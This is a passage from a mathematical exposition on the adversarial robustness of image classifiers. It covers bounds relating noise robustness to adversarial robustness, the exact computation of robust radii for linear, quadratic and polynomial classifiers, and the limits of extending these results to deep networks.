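Fawzi and colleagues draw the noise $n$ uniformly from a sphere of radius $\eta$ around the input, so that every perturbation has the same size and every direction is equally likely. Some directions will nearly always lead across the boundary, so the definition has to tolerate a few failures. Robustness to uniform noise at failure rate $\epsilon$ is the largest radius at which at most a share $\epsilon$ of the noise changes the class:

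$$\Delta_{\text{unif},\epsilon}(x;f) = \max\, \eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_{n\sim\eta\mathbb{S}}\big(f(x)f(x+n)\le 0\big)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a probability, not a perturbation size. The average over all inputs is $\rho_{\text{unif},\epsilon}(f)$.

Suppose an input lies at distance $\Delta$ from a linear classifier's boundary and we add noise $\eta u$, where $u$ is a unit vector in a random direction. The class changes only if the component of $u$ towards the boundary is at least $\Delta/\eta$. The squares of the $d$ components of $u$ add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical component is about $1/\sqrt d$. For a digit image with 784 pixels, random noise typically moves the input towards or away from the boundary by about 1/28 of the noise's length, while an adversarial perturbation of the same length moves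 it the full length towards the boundary.

To bring in the failure rate, note that $\sqrt d$ times one component of $u$ has very nearly a standard normal distribution when $d$ is large. The failure rate is therefore about $\Phi(-\sqrt d\,\Delta/\eta)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\Delta_{\text{unif},\epsilon} \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{z_\epsilon}\,\Delta,$$

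where $z_\epsilon$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\epsilon$. For a failure rate of 1% it is 2.33.

Theorem 5.3 of the 2015 paper is a rigorous version of this. For any linear classifier and any $\epsilon$ below 1/12,

$$\max\big(C_1\sqrt d,\,1\big)\,\rho_{\text{adv}}(f)\;\le\;\rho_{\text{unif},\epsilon}(f)\;\le\;\tilde C_2\,\rho_{\text{adv}}(f)\;\le\;C_2\sqrt d\,\rho_{\text{adv}}(f),$$

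with $C_1 = (2\ln(2/\epsilon))^{-1/2}$, $\tilde C_2 = (1-(12\epsilon)^{1/d})^{-1/2}$ and $C_2 = (1-12\epsilon)^{-1/2}$. The proof replaces the normal approximation with exact bounds on the area of a spherical cap, the piece of the noise sphere that lies beyond the boundary. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, $C_1$ is 0.31 and $C_2$ is 1.07.

The factor depends only weakly on the failure rate, as long as some failures are allowed. Lowering the allowed rate from one in a hundred to one in a million roughly halves the factor. At $\epsilon = 0$ it falls to 1, because a few possible noise directions point straight at the boundary.

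The factor doesn't depend on the distance between the class means. A linear classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of noise even on a task where the class means are too close for it to resist adversarial perturbations. On the images of vertical and horizontal lines, if the brightness difference $a$ shrinks as $0.1/\sqrt d$, the best error-free linear classifier has an average adversarial robustness of 0.1 at every image size. Its noise robustness grows with image size, reaching about 2.1 at 2,500 pixels.

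### The measurements of 2015

Fawzi and colleagues also measured noise robustness on real images. For each training image they drew 500 random perturbations and searched for the largest radius at which no more than 1% of them changed the class. The ratios below are noise robustness divided by the adversarial robustness found by their attack.

| Classifier | Digits: noise | Digits: adversarial | Ratio | Photographs: noise | Photographs: adversarial | Ratio |
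|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.97 | 0.08 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 24 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 2.15 | 0.19 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 24 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 2.51 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 22 |

The digits have 784 features and the colour photographs 3,072, so $\sqrt d/2.33$ is 12.0 for the digits and 23.8 for the photographs. The linear classifiers' ratios match both numbers. The close match is partly luck, since on the photographs an adversarial robustness that rounds to 0.04 is compatible with any ratio from about 21 to 27. The theorem only places the ratio between 9 and 19 on the digits and between 17 and 38 on the photographs.

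The polynomial classifiers have almost the same ratios, although the theorem doesn't cover them. This suggests that their boundaries are fairly flat near a typical image. The comparison excludes the radial classifiers because they often assign one class to small pockets and the other class to the rest of the space. Noise of any size may then fail to change the classification of an image in the larger region.

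### Noise with a preferred direction

The factor $\sqrt d$ relies on the noise treating all directions alike. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, work out what happens when it doesn't. For normally distributed noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled so that its average squared length is 1, the ratio between noise robustness and the robust radius of a linear classifier with weights $w$ is of the order

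$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}.$$

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, this is $\sqrt d$. If all the noise lies along $w$, it is 1, and random noise is about as harmful as an attack. With the brightness classifier for the line images, for example, independent noise in each pixel mostly cancels out in the total brightness, but a flickering lamp that brightens or darkens all pixels together moves the image straight towards or away from the boundary. So "robust to random noise" always means robust to a particular kind of noise, and researchers usually test noise that is independent in each pixel, which is close to the least harmful kind.

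### Curved boundaries and random subspaces

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to curved boundaries and to "semi-random" noise, a mixture of random and adversarial noise. In the semi-random case, the adversary looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation that combines only $m$ randomly chosen directions. The adversary can only move along one random line when $m = 1$ and is unrestricted when $m = d$.

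Against a linear classifier, an adversary restricted to a subspace does best by moving along the projection of the weight vector onto that subspace. If the subspace is random and has dimension $m$, the projection keeps on average a fraction $m/d$ of the weight vector's squared length, or about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. The smallest perturbation within the subspace that changes the label is therefore about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the robust radius. The theorem for linear classifiers gives this result up to constants that depend on $m$ but not on $d$ and approach 1 as $m$ grows.

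Because of the square root, an adversary confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the smallest possible one, which may still be too faint to notice. For a photograph of about 150,000 numbers, allowing ten random directions instead of one lowers the factor from roughly 390 to roughly 120. An adversary who could choose the subspace would probably do better, as *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) points out. In one demonstration, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The text was invisible in the resulting image, which the network labelled "pineapple".

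For curved boundaries they need the curvature to be small. They define it as $\kappa = 1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. (This $\kappa$ has nothing to do with the distance between training images that the 2015 paper calls κ.) If $r$ is the robust radius, the condition is

$$\kappa\, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

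where $\zeta_2$ is a constant slightly above 1 for large $m$ and much larger for small $m$.

A rough calculation explains the form of this condition. A perturbation in the subspace travels a distance of about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ departs from a flat one by about $r^2d/(2mR)$. The flat calculation holds only if this departure is small compared with $r$, so $R$ has to be large compared with $rd/m$. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, the condition requires $R$ to be at least 500 times the robust radius. For a single random direction on a photograph represented by 150,000 numbers, $R$ has to be at least 750,000 times the robust radius, and in fact far more because $\zeta_2$ is large when $m = 1$.

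Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested this prediction on four deep networks: two versions of a small network called LeNet, one trained on digits and the other on CIFAR-10 photographs, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation in a random subspace and the smallest without restriction. The first should be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the second. The measured ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times this value for every network and every subspace size, from a quarter of the dimensions down to a hundredth.

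This is strong evidence for the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule over that range, but weaker evidence for purely random noise, because the reported measurements stop at 1% of the dimensions. The researchers didn't measure $\kappa$, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where regions of different classes meet. The boundary of a piecewise linear network can also have sharp corners, where $\kappa$ is infinite. Franceschi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming only that, near the input, the boundary lies between two parallel planes that are close together.

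### From errors in noise to distance

For a linear classifier we can also run the calculation backwards and infer the robust radius from the failure rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image is misclassified, the distance to the nearest error is exactly

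$$d(x,E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $E$ is the set of misclassified points. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 photograph the noise itself has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5, which is again about 24 times larger. A 1% error rate under heavy noise looks respectable, but for a linear classifier it implies an adversarial perturbation that nobody would see.

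Ford and colleagues checked whether deep networks follow the same linear relationship. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. They tested networks with ordinary training, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from these networks' performance in noise, and that explaining them does not require a strange decision boundary.

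That seems right for typical images, but individual images can differ greatly from the prediction. In one slice through a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. But an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, so the rate of one kind of error in noise tells us little about the boundary with another class.

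The paper also has a theorem that needs no assumption about the classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share $\mu$ (below one half) of noisy copies is misclassified, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when the boundary is flat. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the original image can be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, and most noisy copies are within 0.2 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the original photograph is 5.7 away from one. The measurements show that real networks don't look like this, but the theorem alone doesn't rule it out.

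Poor accuracy in noise is still a useful warning that a defence may not withstand adversarial perturbations. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet networks that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. An adversarially trained digit classifier was an exception. It withstood small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations better than an ordinary classifier, but at $\sigma = 0.3$ it got only 78% of noisy digits right, compared with 97% for the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which helps against small changes to every pixel but does little against large ones.

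### What a passed noise test establishes

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how often random noise flips the class of images that an attack can flip. For each image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to a fixed multiple of the size of the successful attack, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed its class.

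For networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes, the attack flipped 90% of test images. Random noise up to five times as large as the attack's perturbation flipped only 2.6% of the images the attack had flipped, and noise up to ten times as large flipped 41%. Noise had even less effect on ImageNet, whose images have more dimensions. The attack flipped 94% of images for ResNet50, and noise up to ten times as large flipped 2.5% of those. For VGG-19, the figures were 97% and 1.4%.

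A flat boundary at the attack's distance would give a figure close to zero, far below the 41% observed. The attack's perturbations may have been longer than necessary. If they were typically about 1.6 times the robust radius, a flat boundary would account for the result. Boundaries that bend towards the image would also raise the figure, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

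The evidence is mixed on whether training on noisy images improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, but Sutton and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy and no significant drop in the share of images whose predicted label an attack could change. Results agree more on whether adversarial training improves robustness to random noise. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reports that it often does, as one would expect if adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data.

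Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 noisy copies of an image correctly. With 95% confidence, its failure rate at that noise level is below 0.3%. If the classifier is linear, the boundary is then at least $2.75\sigma$ away. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and $\sigma = 0.1$, this distance is 0.27, while the noise used to establish it has length of about 5.5. The bound grows very slowly with more samples. Showing that the boundary is at least $5\sigma$ away would take about ten million noisy copies, all labeled correctly.

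For a deep network, the same test gives no lower bound on the robust radius. A thin region of errors can lie right next to the image and contain so little of the noise that no feasible number of samples would hit it. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) describes the difference using the probability that noise within a given ball leaves the class unchanged, and an adversarial perturbation exists in the ball if that probability is even slightly below one. A thousand samples can't distinguish a probability of one from 0.9999. Randomized smoothing does obtain a certificate from noisy copies of the image, but the certificate applies to a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over those copies.

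## When can the robust radius of a simple classifier be computed exactly?

The robust radius of a linear classifier has a formula, so we can compute it without sampling noise. A quadratic classifier has no such formula in general, but under the Euclidean norm we can calculate its robust radius to any precision by solving an equation in one unknown. Under $\ell_\infty$ the same problem is computationally hard, and for polynomials of higher degree the known exact methods handle only small examples.

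### Linear classifiers

A perturbation $r$ changes the score $w^Tx+b$ by $w^Tr$, so it reaches the boundary only if $|w^Tr|$ is at least $|w^Tx+b|$. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do:

$$|w^Tr| \le \|w\|_q\,\|r\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

Mathematicians call $\|\cdot\|_q$ the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. Some perturbation always attains equality, so the robust radius is

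$$\Delta_p(x) = \frac{|w^Tx+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation points along $w$. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves every feature by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The score 10 − x − y equals 4 at (3, 3), and dividing it by √2 and by 2 gives the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii found earlier.

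The formula assumes that features can take any value. Pixel values are bounded, which limits the adversary, so for images the formula gives a lower bound on the true radius. In the $\ell_\infty$ case the true radius is still easy to compute. For a given ε, the adversary's best move is to shift each pixel in the direction that brings the score closer to zero, by ε or to the end of the pixel's range, whichever comes first. The true radius is the smallest ε at which the score reaches zero.

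With several classes, each with its own weights $w_j$, the gap between the winning score and any rival's is itself a linear function. The robust radius is the smallest of the pairwise distances:

$$\Delta_p(x) = \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|_q}.$$

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the runner-up scores 1 below the winner and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1. The boundary between them is then 1 unit away. If a third class scores 2 below the winner but the weight difference has length 4, its boundary is only 0.5 units away.

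Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* that, for any classifier with continuous scores and a unique winning class $c$ at the input, the robust radius is the smallest pairwise distance, meaning the distance from the input to the nearest point where $c$ ties with any other class. Their argument is that if a third class scores higher than both $c$ and $j$ at a point where those two tie, it must already have tied with $c$ at a nearer point on the straight line from the input.

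Brau and colleagues' Lipschitz certificate for multi-class models is weaker, even for a linear classifier. In the Euclidean case, it divides the gap between the top two scores by $\sqrt2L$, where $L$ is a single Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores. In the three-class example, $\sqrt2L$ is at least 4, so the certificate is at most 0.25, half the true radius.

### Cheap bounds for a quadratic classifier

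A general quadratic score has the form $f(x) = x^TAx + b^Tx + c$, where $b$ is now a list of numbers. One example is $f(x) = x_1^2+4x_2^2-4$, whose boundary is an ellipse that extends 2 units from the origin along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. The input (1, 0) lies inside the ellipse and has a score of −3. How far is it from the boundary?

An attacker would probably follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The gradient is $(2x_1, 8x_2)$, which at (1, 0) is (2, 0). Moving in that direction meets the boundary at (2, 0), so the robust radius is at most 1. A linear approximation of the score divides 3 by the gradient's length, 2, and gives 1.5. This is a valid but looser upper bound, because the score is convex and so rises at least as fast as the approximation assumes. In general, the linear estimate can be too high or too low. At (3, 0), outside the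 ellipse, it gives 5/6, although the boundary is 1 unit away.

A Lipschitz constant certifies a lower bound on the robust radius. Inside the ellipse, the gradient is longest at (0, ±1), where its length is 8. The straight path from the input to the nearest boundary point stays inside the ellipse, so the score rises by at most 8 per unit of distance. It must rise by 3 to reach the boundary, so the boundary is at least 3/8 = 0.375 away. Much of the gap between this bound and the exact radius comes from using the gradient at points far from the input. If we use only gradients inside the certified ball, the same argument certifies a radius of 0.586.

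A curvature bound does better. The second derivatives of the score are 2 and 8, so the slope in any direction grows by at most 8 per unit of distance. It is at most 2 at the start. After a distance $t$, the score has therefore risen by at most $2t+4t^2$, and setting this equal to 3 gives

$$t = \frac{-2+\sqrt{52}}{8} \approx 0.651.$$

This bound is smaller than the true radius because it assumes that the slope is steepest and the curvature strongest in the same direction. At (1, 0), the slope is along the first axis, but the curvature is strongest along the second. Researchers use both kinds of certificate for deep networks, where computing the exact distance is usually infeasible.

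### Solving for the nearest point

The robust radius of the ellipse example is now known to be between 0.651 and 1. To find it exactly, let $u$ be the input and look for the boundary point $x$ that minimises $\|x-u\|_2^2$. At the nearest point, the line back to $u$ must be perpendicular to the boundary, since otherwise sliding along the boundary would shorten it. The gradient of $f$ is also perpendicular to the boundary, so $2(x-u)+\mu\nabla f(x)=0$ for some number $\mu$, the Lagrange multiplier. The gradient is $2Ax+b$, which gives

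$$(I+\mu A)\,x = u-\tfrac{\mu}{2}b.$$

Rotating the coordinates so that $A$ is diagonal, with eigenvalues $\sigma_i$, splits this into a separate equation for each coordinate:

$$x_i(\mu) = \frac{u_i-\mu b_i/2}{1+\mu\sigma_i}.$$

Putting these coordinates back into $f(x)=0$ leaves one equation with one unknown, however many features there are:

$$\sum_i\big(\sigma_i\,x_i(\mu)^2+b_i\,x_i(\mu)\big)+c=0.$$

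For the ellipse the coordinate equations are $(1+\mu)x_1=1$ and $(1+4\mu)x_2=0$. The second one holds if $x_2=0$ or if $\mu=-1/4$.

- If $x_2=0$, the boundary points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), at distances 1 and 3.
- If $\mu=-1/4$, then $x_1=4/3$. The boundary equation gives $4x_2^2=4-16/9$, so $x_2=\pm\sqrt5/3$. Both points are at a distance of $\sqrt{1/9+5/9}=\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.816.

The robust radius is therefore 0.816. The gradient attack ended at (2, 0), a local maximum of the distance from the input to points on the boundary, so nearby boundary points on either side are closer to the input.

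### Why the global minimum can be found

The ellipse has only four candidates, so we can compare them all. A quadratic classifier on 784 pixels can have up to 1,568 candidates. The problem is also nonconvex, because the point halfway between two boundary points is generally not on the boundary, and a search that only moves to nearer points could stop at a local minimum that isn't global. But we can use the multiplier to check whether a candidate is the global minimum.

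Consider the function $L_\mu(x)=\|x-u\|_2^2+\mu f(x)$. On the boundary $f$ is zero, so $L_\mu$ equals the squared distance to the input. If $I+\mu A$ has no negative eigenvalue, $L_\mu$ is convex, and a candidate with that multiplier minimises $L_\mu$ over the whole space. No other boundary point can then be closer to the input. For the ellipse with $\mu=-1/4$, completing the square gives

$$(x_1-1)^2+x_2^2-\tfrac14\big(x_1^2+4x_2^2-4\big)=\tfrac34\big(x_1-\tfrac43\big)^2+\tfrac23.$$

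Every boundary point therefore has a squared distance of at least 2/3, which proves the radius. The point (2, 0) fails the test because it has $\mu=-1/2$, which makes $1+4\mu$ negative.

If the classifier uses both classes, a suitable multiplier always exists by the S-lemma. This theorem states that if a quadratic function $g$ is nonnegative wherever another quadratic function $h$ is nonnegative, and $h$ is positive somewhere, then $g-\nu h$ is nonnegative everywhere for some number $\nu\ge0$. If the input has a negative score and robust radius $\Delta$, every point with a nonnegative score is at least $\Delta$ away. The lemma therefore applies with $g=\|x-u\|_2^2-\Delta^2$ and $h=f$, and $\mu=-\nu$ passes the test. Xia (2014), in *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, dates the classical result to Yakubovich in 1971 and studies the version with the condition $h=0$ in place of $h\ge0$,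 a special case of which Finsler proposed in 1937.

The geometric reason is called hidden convexity. If we plot every point of the input space by its squared distance from the input and its score, the resulting region of the plane is convex when there are at least two features, even though the boundary in the input space is curved. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) credits Polyak with a convexity theorem for two quadratic functions, one of which is strictly convex, as squared distance is. It also notes that the property generally fails for systems of several quadratic inequalities.

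If the input has a negative score and the largest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\max}$ is positive, the multiplier $\mu$ must lie between $-1/\sigma_{\max}$ and 0. The score of $x(\mu)$ never decreases as $\mu$ falls from 0, so repeatedly halving the interval finds $\mu$ to any desired precision. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (2021) derives a case of this for hyperbolas whose matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1. In that case, apart from special inputs, the correct multiplier is the only root between −1 and 1, where $I+\mu A$ has no negative eigenvalue. For a 784-pixel classifier, the slowest step is finding the eigenvalues of a 784-by-784 matrix, which is routine.

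### The degenerate case

The input (1, 0) is special in this sense. Its second coordinate is zero, so the formula for $x_2(\mu)$ gives zero divided by $1+4\mu$, and the one-variable equation reduces to $1/(1+\mu)^2=4$, whose roots are −1/2 and −3/2. The correct value, −1/4, is missing because the formula divides by zero there. A program that solved only this equation would return a radius of 1, the same wrong answer as the gradient attack.

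As $\mu$ falls from 0 to −1/4, the score of $x(\mu)$ rises from −3 to −20/9 but never reaches zero, so searching the permitted interval this way finds no boundary point. Instead, set $\mu$ to the end of the interval, −1/4, where the equation $(1+4\mu)x_2=0$ holds for any $x_2$, and choose $x_2$ so that the point lands on the boundary. Two values of $x_2$ do this, so the input has two nearest boundary points.

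Checking whether any perturbation of size at most ε can change a quadratic classifier's decision is a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a quadratic function within a ball. The hard case, as optimisation researchers call it, can arise when the linear part of the function has no component along the eigenvectors with the extreme eigenvalue. *Path-Distinguishability Gaps at Fixed Visibility in Noisy Qubit Interferometers* (2026), a physics paper that maximises a quadratic over a disk, also has to handle this case separately.

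Exact zeros are rare in real data. If we move the input to $(1, 0.01)$, the ordinary equation has a root at about −0.247 and gives the correct radius, 0.807. But the exception is easy to forget, and *Projection onto the parabola* (2025) points out that an earlier published formula for the nearest point on a parabola omits inputs on the axis of symmetry, some of which have two nearest points. On the ellipse, inputs $(t,0)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1.5 have two nearest points. For $t$ from 1.5 to 2, the nearest point is $(2,0)$, and the gradient attack finds it.

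### Quadratic classifiers under $\ell_\infty$

Under $\ell_\infty$, the ball around the input is a box. The ellipse's score is convex, so its highest value in a box is at a corner. Around (1, 0), the corners with the highest score are $(1+\varepsilon,\pm\varepsilon)$, and solving $(1+\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon^2=4$ gives a robust radius of 0.6. Checking every corner is easy for a square, which has four, but a box in 784 dimensions has $2^{784}$ corners.

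No known method quickly computes the exact $\ell_\infty$ radius for every quadratic classifier. Suppose we want to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. Give person $i$ the number $x_i=1$ if they are on the first team and $x_i=-1$ if they are on the second. The number of separated pairs is $\frac14\sum(x_i-x_j)^2$, summed over all pairs of rivals. A quadratic classifier whose score is this sum minus a positive constant $k$ has an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\sqrt{k/N}$ at the origin, where $N$ is the largest number of pairs that any split can separate. A fast method for computing exact radii would therefore also find $N$ quickly. But finding $N$ is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, and researchers widely believe that no method can solve every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

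*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the S-lemma as essentially the dividing line between problems that can be solved exactly and those that are hard. Problems with a single ellipsoid of allowed changes can be solved exactly, while those with flat-faced sets or intersections of several ellipsoids are hard. This affects the Euclidean case too, because pixel limits restrict the allowed images to the part of a ball that lies inside a box. *Trust–Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) states that optimising a quadratic over such a set is also NP-hard. For images, the radius from the multiplier equation is therefore a certificate, and it equals the true radius only if one of the nearest points is a valid image.

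A semidefinite relaxation gives a certificate under $\ell_\infty$ in a reasonable time. It replaces each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most ε, and each product of two coordinates with the inner product of their vectors. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high. If that maximum is too low to change the class, no perturbation in the box changes it. For the ellipse, the relaxation is exact and gives 0.6. It is not exact for three people who are all rivals of one another, with $k=2$. Splitting them into two groups separates at most two of the three pairs, so the true radius is 1. The relaxation replaces the plus or minus sign that marks each person's group with a vector, and three vectors can all point 120 degrees apart. It therefore counts 2.25 separated pairs instead of 2 and certifies a radius of $\sqrt{2/2.25}$,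 or about 0.94.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, use convex relaxations both to certify robustness and to find attacks. They search a box of size γδ for a perturbation that raises the score at least as much as the best perturbation in a box of size δ. If the perturbation they find changes the class, it is an attack of size at most γδ; otherwise, no adversarial perturbation of size δ exists. For some inputs, the method finds an attack in the larger box even though the smaller box is safe, so finding an attack does not show that one of size δ exists.

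Awasthi and colleagues also use the search to train quadratic classifiers. With $n$ features, the radius at which they can guarantee low error is smaller than the best possible by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, while for linear classifiers there is no loss. They prove that some loss is unavoidable for quadratic classifiers if the computation has to be fast. Even when a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists, finding one that matches its radius is computationally hard, and remains so if we tolerate any constant error rate below 25%. Measuring the robustness of a given quadratic classifier can also be hard.

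### Polynomials of higher degree

Alexandr and colleagues study networks in which each hidden unit raises a weighted sum to a fixed power $d$, such as 2 or 3. Every score is then a polynomial, so the nearest boundary point satisfies polynomial equations like those for the ellipse. They measure how hard this point is to find by the Euclidean distance degree. This is the number of boundary points, including complex-valued ones, where the line to a typical input is perpendicular to the boundary.

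For an ellipse or a hyperbola the degree is 4, and for the input (1, 0) all four points are real. A parabola has degree 3, and a circle or a pair of crossing lines has degree 2. In more dimensions, the degree is $2r$ for ellipsoids and hyperboloids, $2r+1$ for paraboloids, and $2r-2$ for cones and pairs of crossing planes, where $r$ is the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues of $A$. The paraboloid formula agrees with *Projecting onto rectangular hyperbolic paraboloids in Hilbert space* (2022), in which the multiplier solves an equation of degree five, since those surfaces have $r=2$. The quadratic classifier that distinguishes vertical lines from horizontal ones has two crossing planes as its boundary, so the degree is 2 and the radius is the distance to the nearer plane.

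For quadratic classifiers, the degree overstates the difficulty because the S-lemma tells us which candidate is correct. No such test is available for higher-degree polynomials in general, so the number of candidates matters more. With $n$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ units and typical weights, the degree is

$$d\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}(d-1)^i, \qquad m=\min(n,h).$$

With squares this is $2m$, but with cubes it is $3(2^m-1)$, which roughly doubles each time $m$ increases by one. Adding hidden layers raises it further, because $s$ hidden layers produce a polynomial of degree $d^s$.

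| Inputs | Hidden layer widths | Power | Distance degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 2 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 328 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 333 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 81 |

Narrow layers lower the degree, especially if they come first. In the last row, the first layer reduces three inputs to two weighted sums, so the boundary problem is effectively two-dimensional.

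They also computed the degree for a simplified attention layer (a component of language models) without the usual softmax step. With ten input numbers, the degree ranged from 7 to 1,155 depending on the layer's dimensions, compared with 3,069 for a typical cubic surface. Not all the candidates are real points. For random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, the expected number of real candidates grows no faster than $d^{n/2}$ as the power increases, while the total grows like $d^n$.

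Alexandr and colleagues use homotopy continuation to find the candidates. The method starts from an easier system of equations whose solutions are known and gradually changes it into the system for the nearest point. It follows each solution by predicting its next position and then correcting it with Newton's method. A random complex constant in the intermediate equations keeps the paths from colliding, with probability one. The algorithm then discards the complex solutions and takes the real one closest to the input. It repeats this for each rival class, and the smallest distance is the robust radius. The algorithm has to follow the complex paths too, so the small number of real candidates doesn't save much work.

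The method's guarantee covers only isolated solutions. Rotating the ellipse around its long axis gives the surface $x_1^2+4x_2^2+4x_3^2=4$, on which the input (1, 0, 0) has a whole circle of nearest points, 0.816 away. The only isolated solutions are (±2, 0, 0), so an algorithm that kept just those would report a radius of 1. Such inputs are exceptional, but the error is dangerous because it makes the reported radius too large. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, even when the method finds the correct solution.

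The tests of the algorithm used small networks with eight inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units. In 80 of the 160 test cases, an adversarial perturbation was planted just inside the radius being checked, and the algorithm correctly certified none of them. In the other 80, it found a perturbation within the radius in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the network and the radius. The test would expose a method that certifies radii that are too large, but it doesn't check the exact radii, because finding any boundary point within the radius is enough to pass.

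Each case took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with squares and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubes. By the formula, the cubic networks have 189 candidates with 6 hidden units and 765 with 10, yet the larger networks took slightly less time, so the distance degree is only a rough guide to running time at this size. For images, a cubic network with 784 inputs and at least as many hidden units would have about $3\times10^{236}$ candidates, which is too many to compute.

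## Do the limits for simple classifiers carry over to deep networks?

The general inequality of 2015 holds for any classifier that satisfies assumption (A), including many deep networks. But it gives a usable limit only if we know the constant $\tau$, and Fawzi and colleagues left finding $\tau$ for deep networks to future work. Other researchers have proved limits that hold for every classifier, under strong assumptions about the data. The main dispute is whether images meet those assumptions.

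### What the 2015 inequality lacks

Many networks use the ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their scores are piecewise linear, so (A) holds with $\gamma = 1$. It bounds the distance to the boundary from above, whereas a Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds it from below:

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{L} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{adv}}(x;f) \;\le\; \tau\,|f(x)|.$$

For a linear classifier, $1/L$ and $\tau$ both equal $1/\|w\|_2$, but for a network they can differ greatly. Suppose the score dips to 0.01 at some point whose nearest boundary is 5 units away. Then $\tau$ is at least 500, and if the average absolute score is 1, the upper bound on average robustness is also at least 500. One such dip makes the bound this loose even if no real input comes near it, because (A) has to hold at every point of length up to $M$. Better estimates of $L$ don't help, since they only give a lower bound on $\tau$,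 namely $1/L$.

The inequality also requires an upper bound on the difference between the two classes' average scores. The class means give this bound for linear classifiers, and the second-moment matrices give it for quadratic ones. But a deep network's average score isn't determined by any small set of moments.

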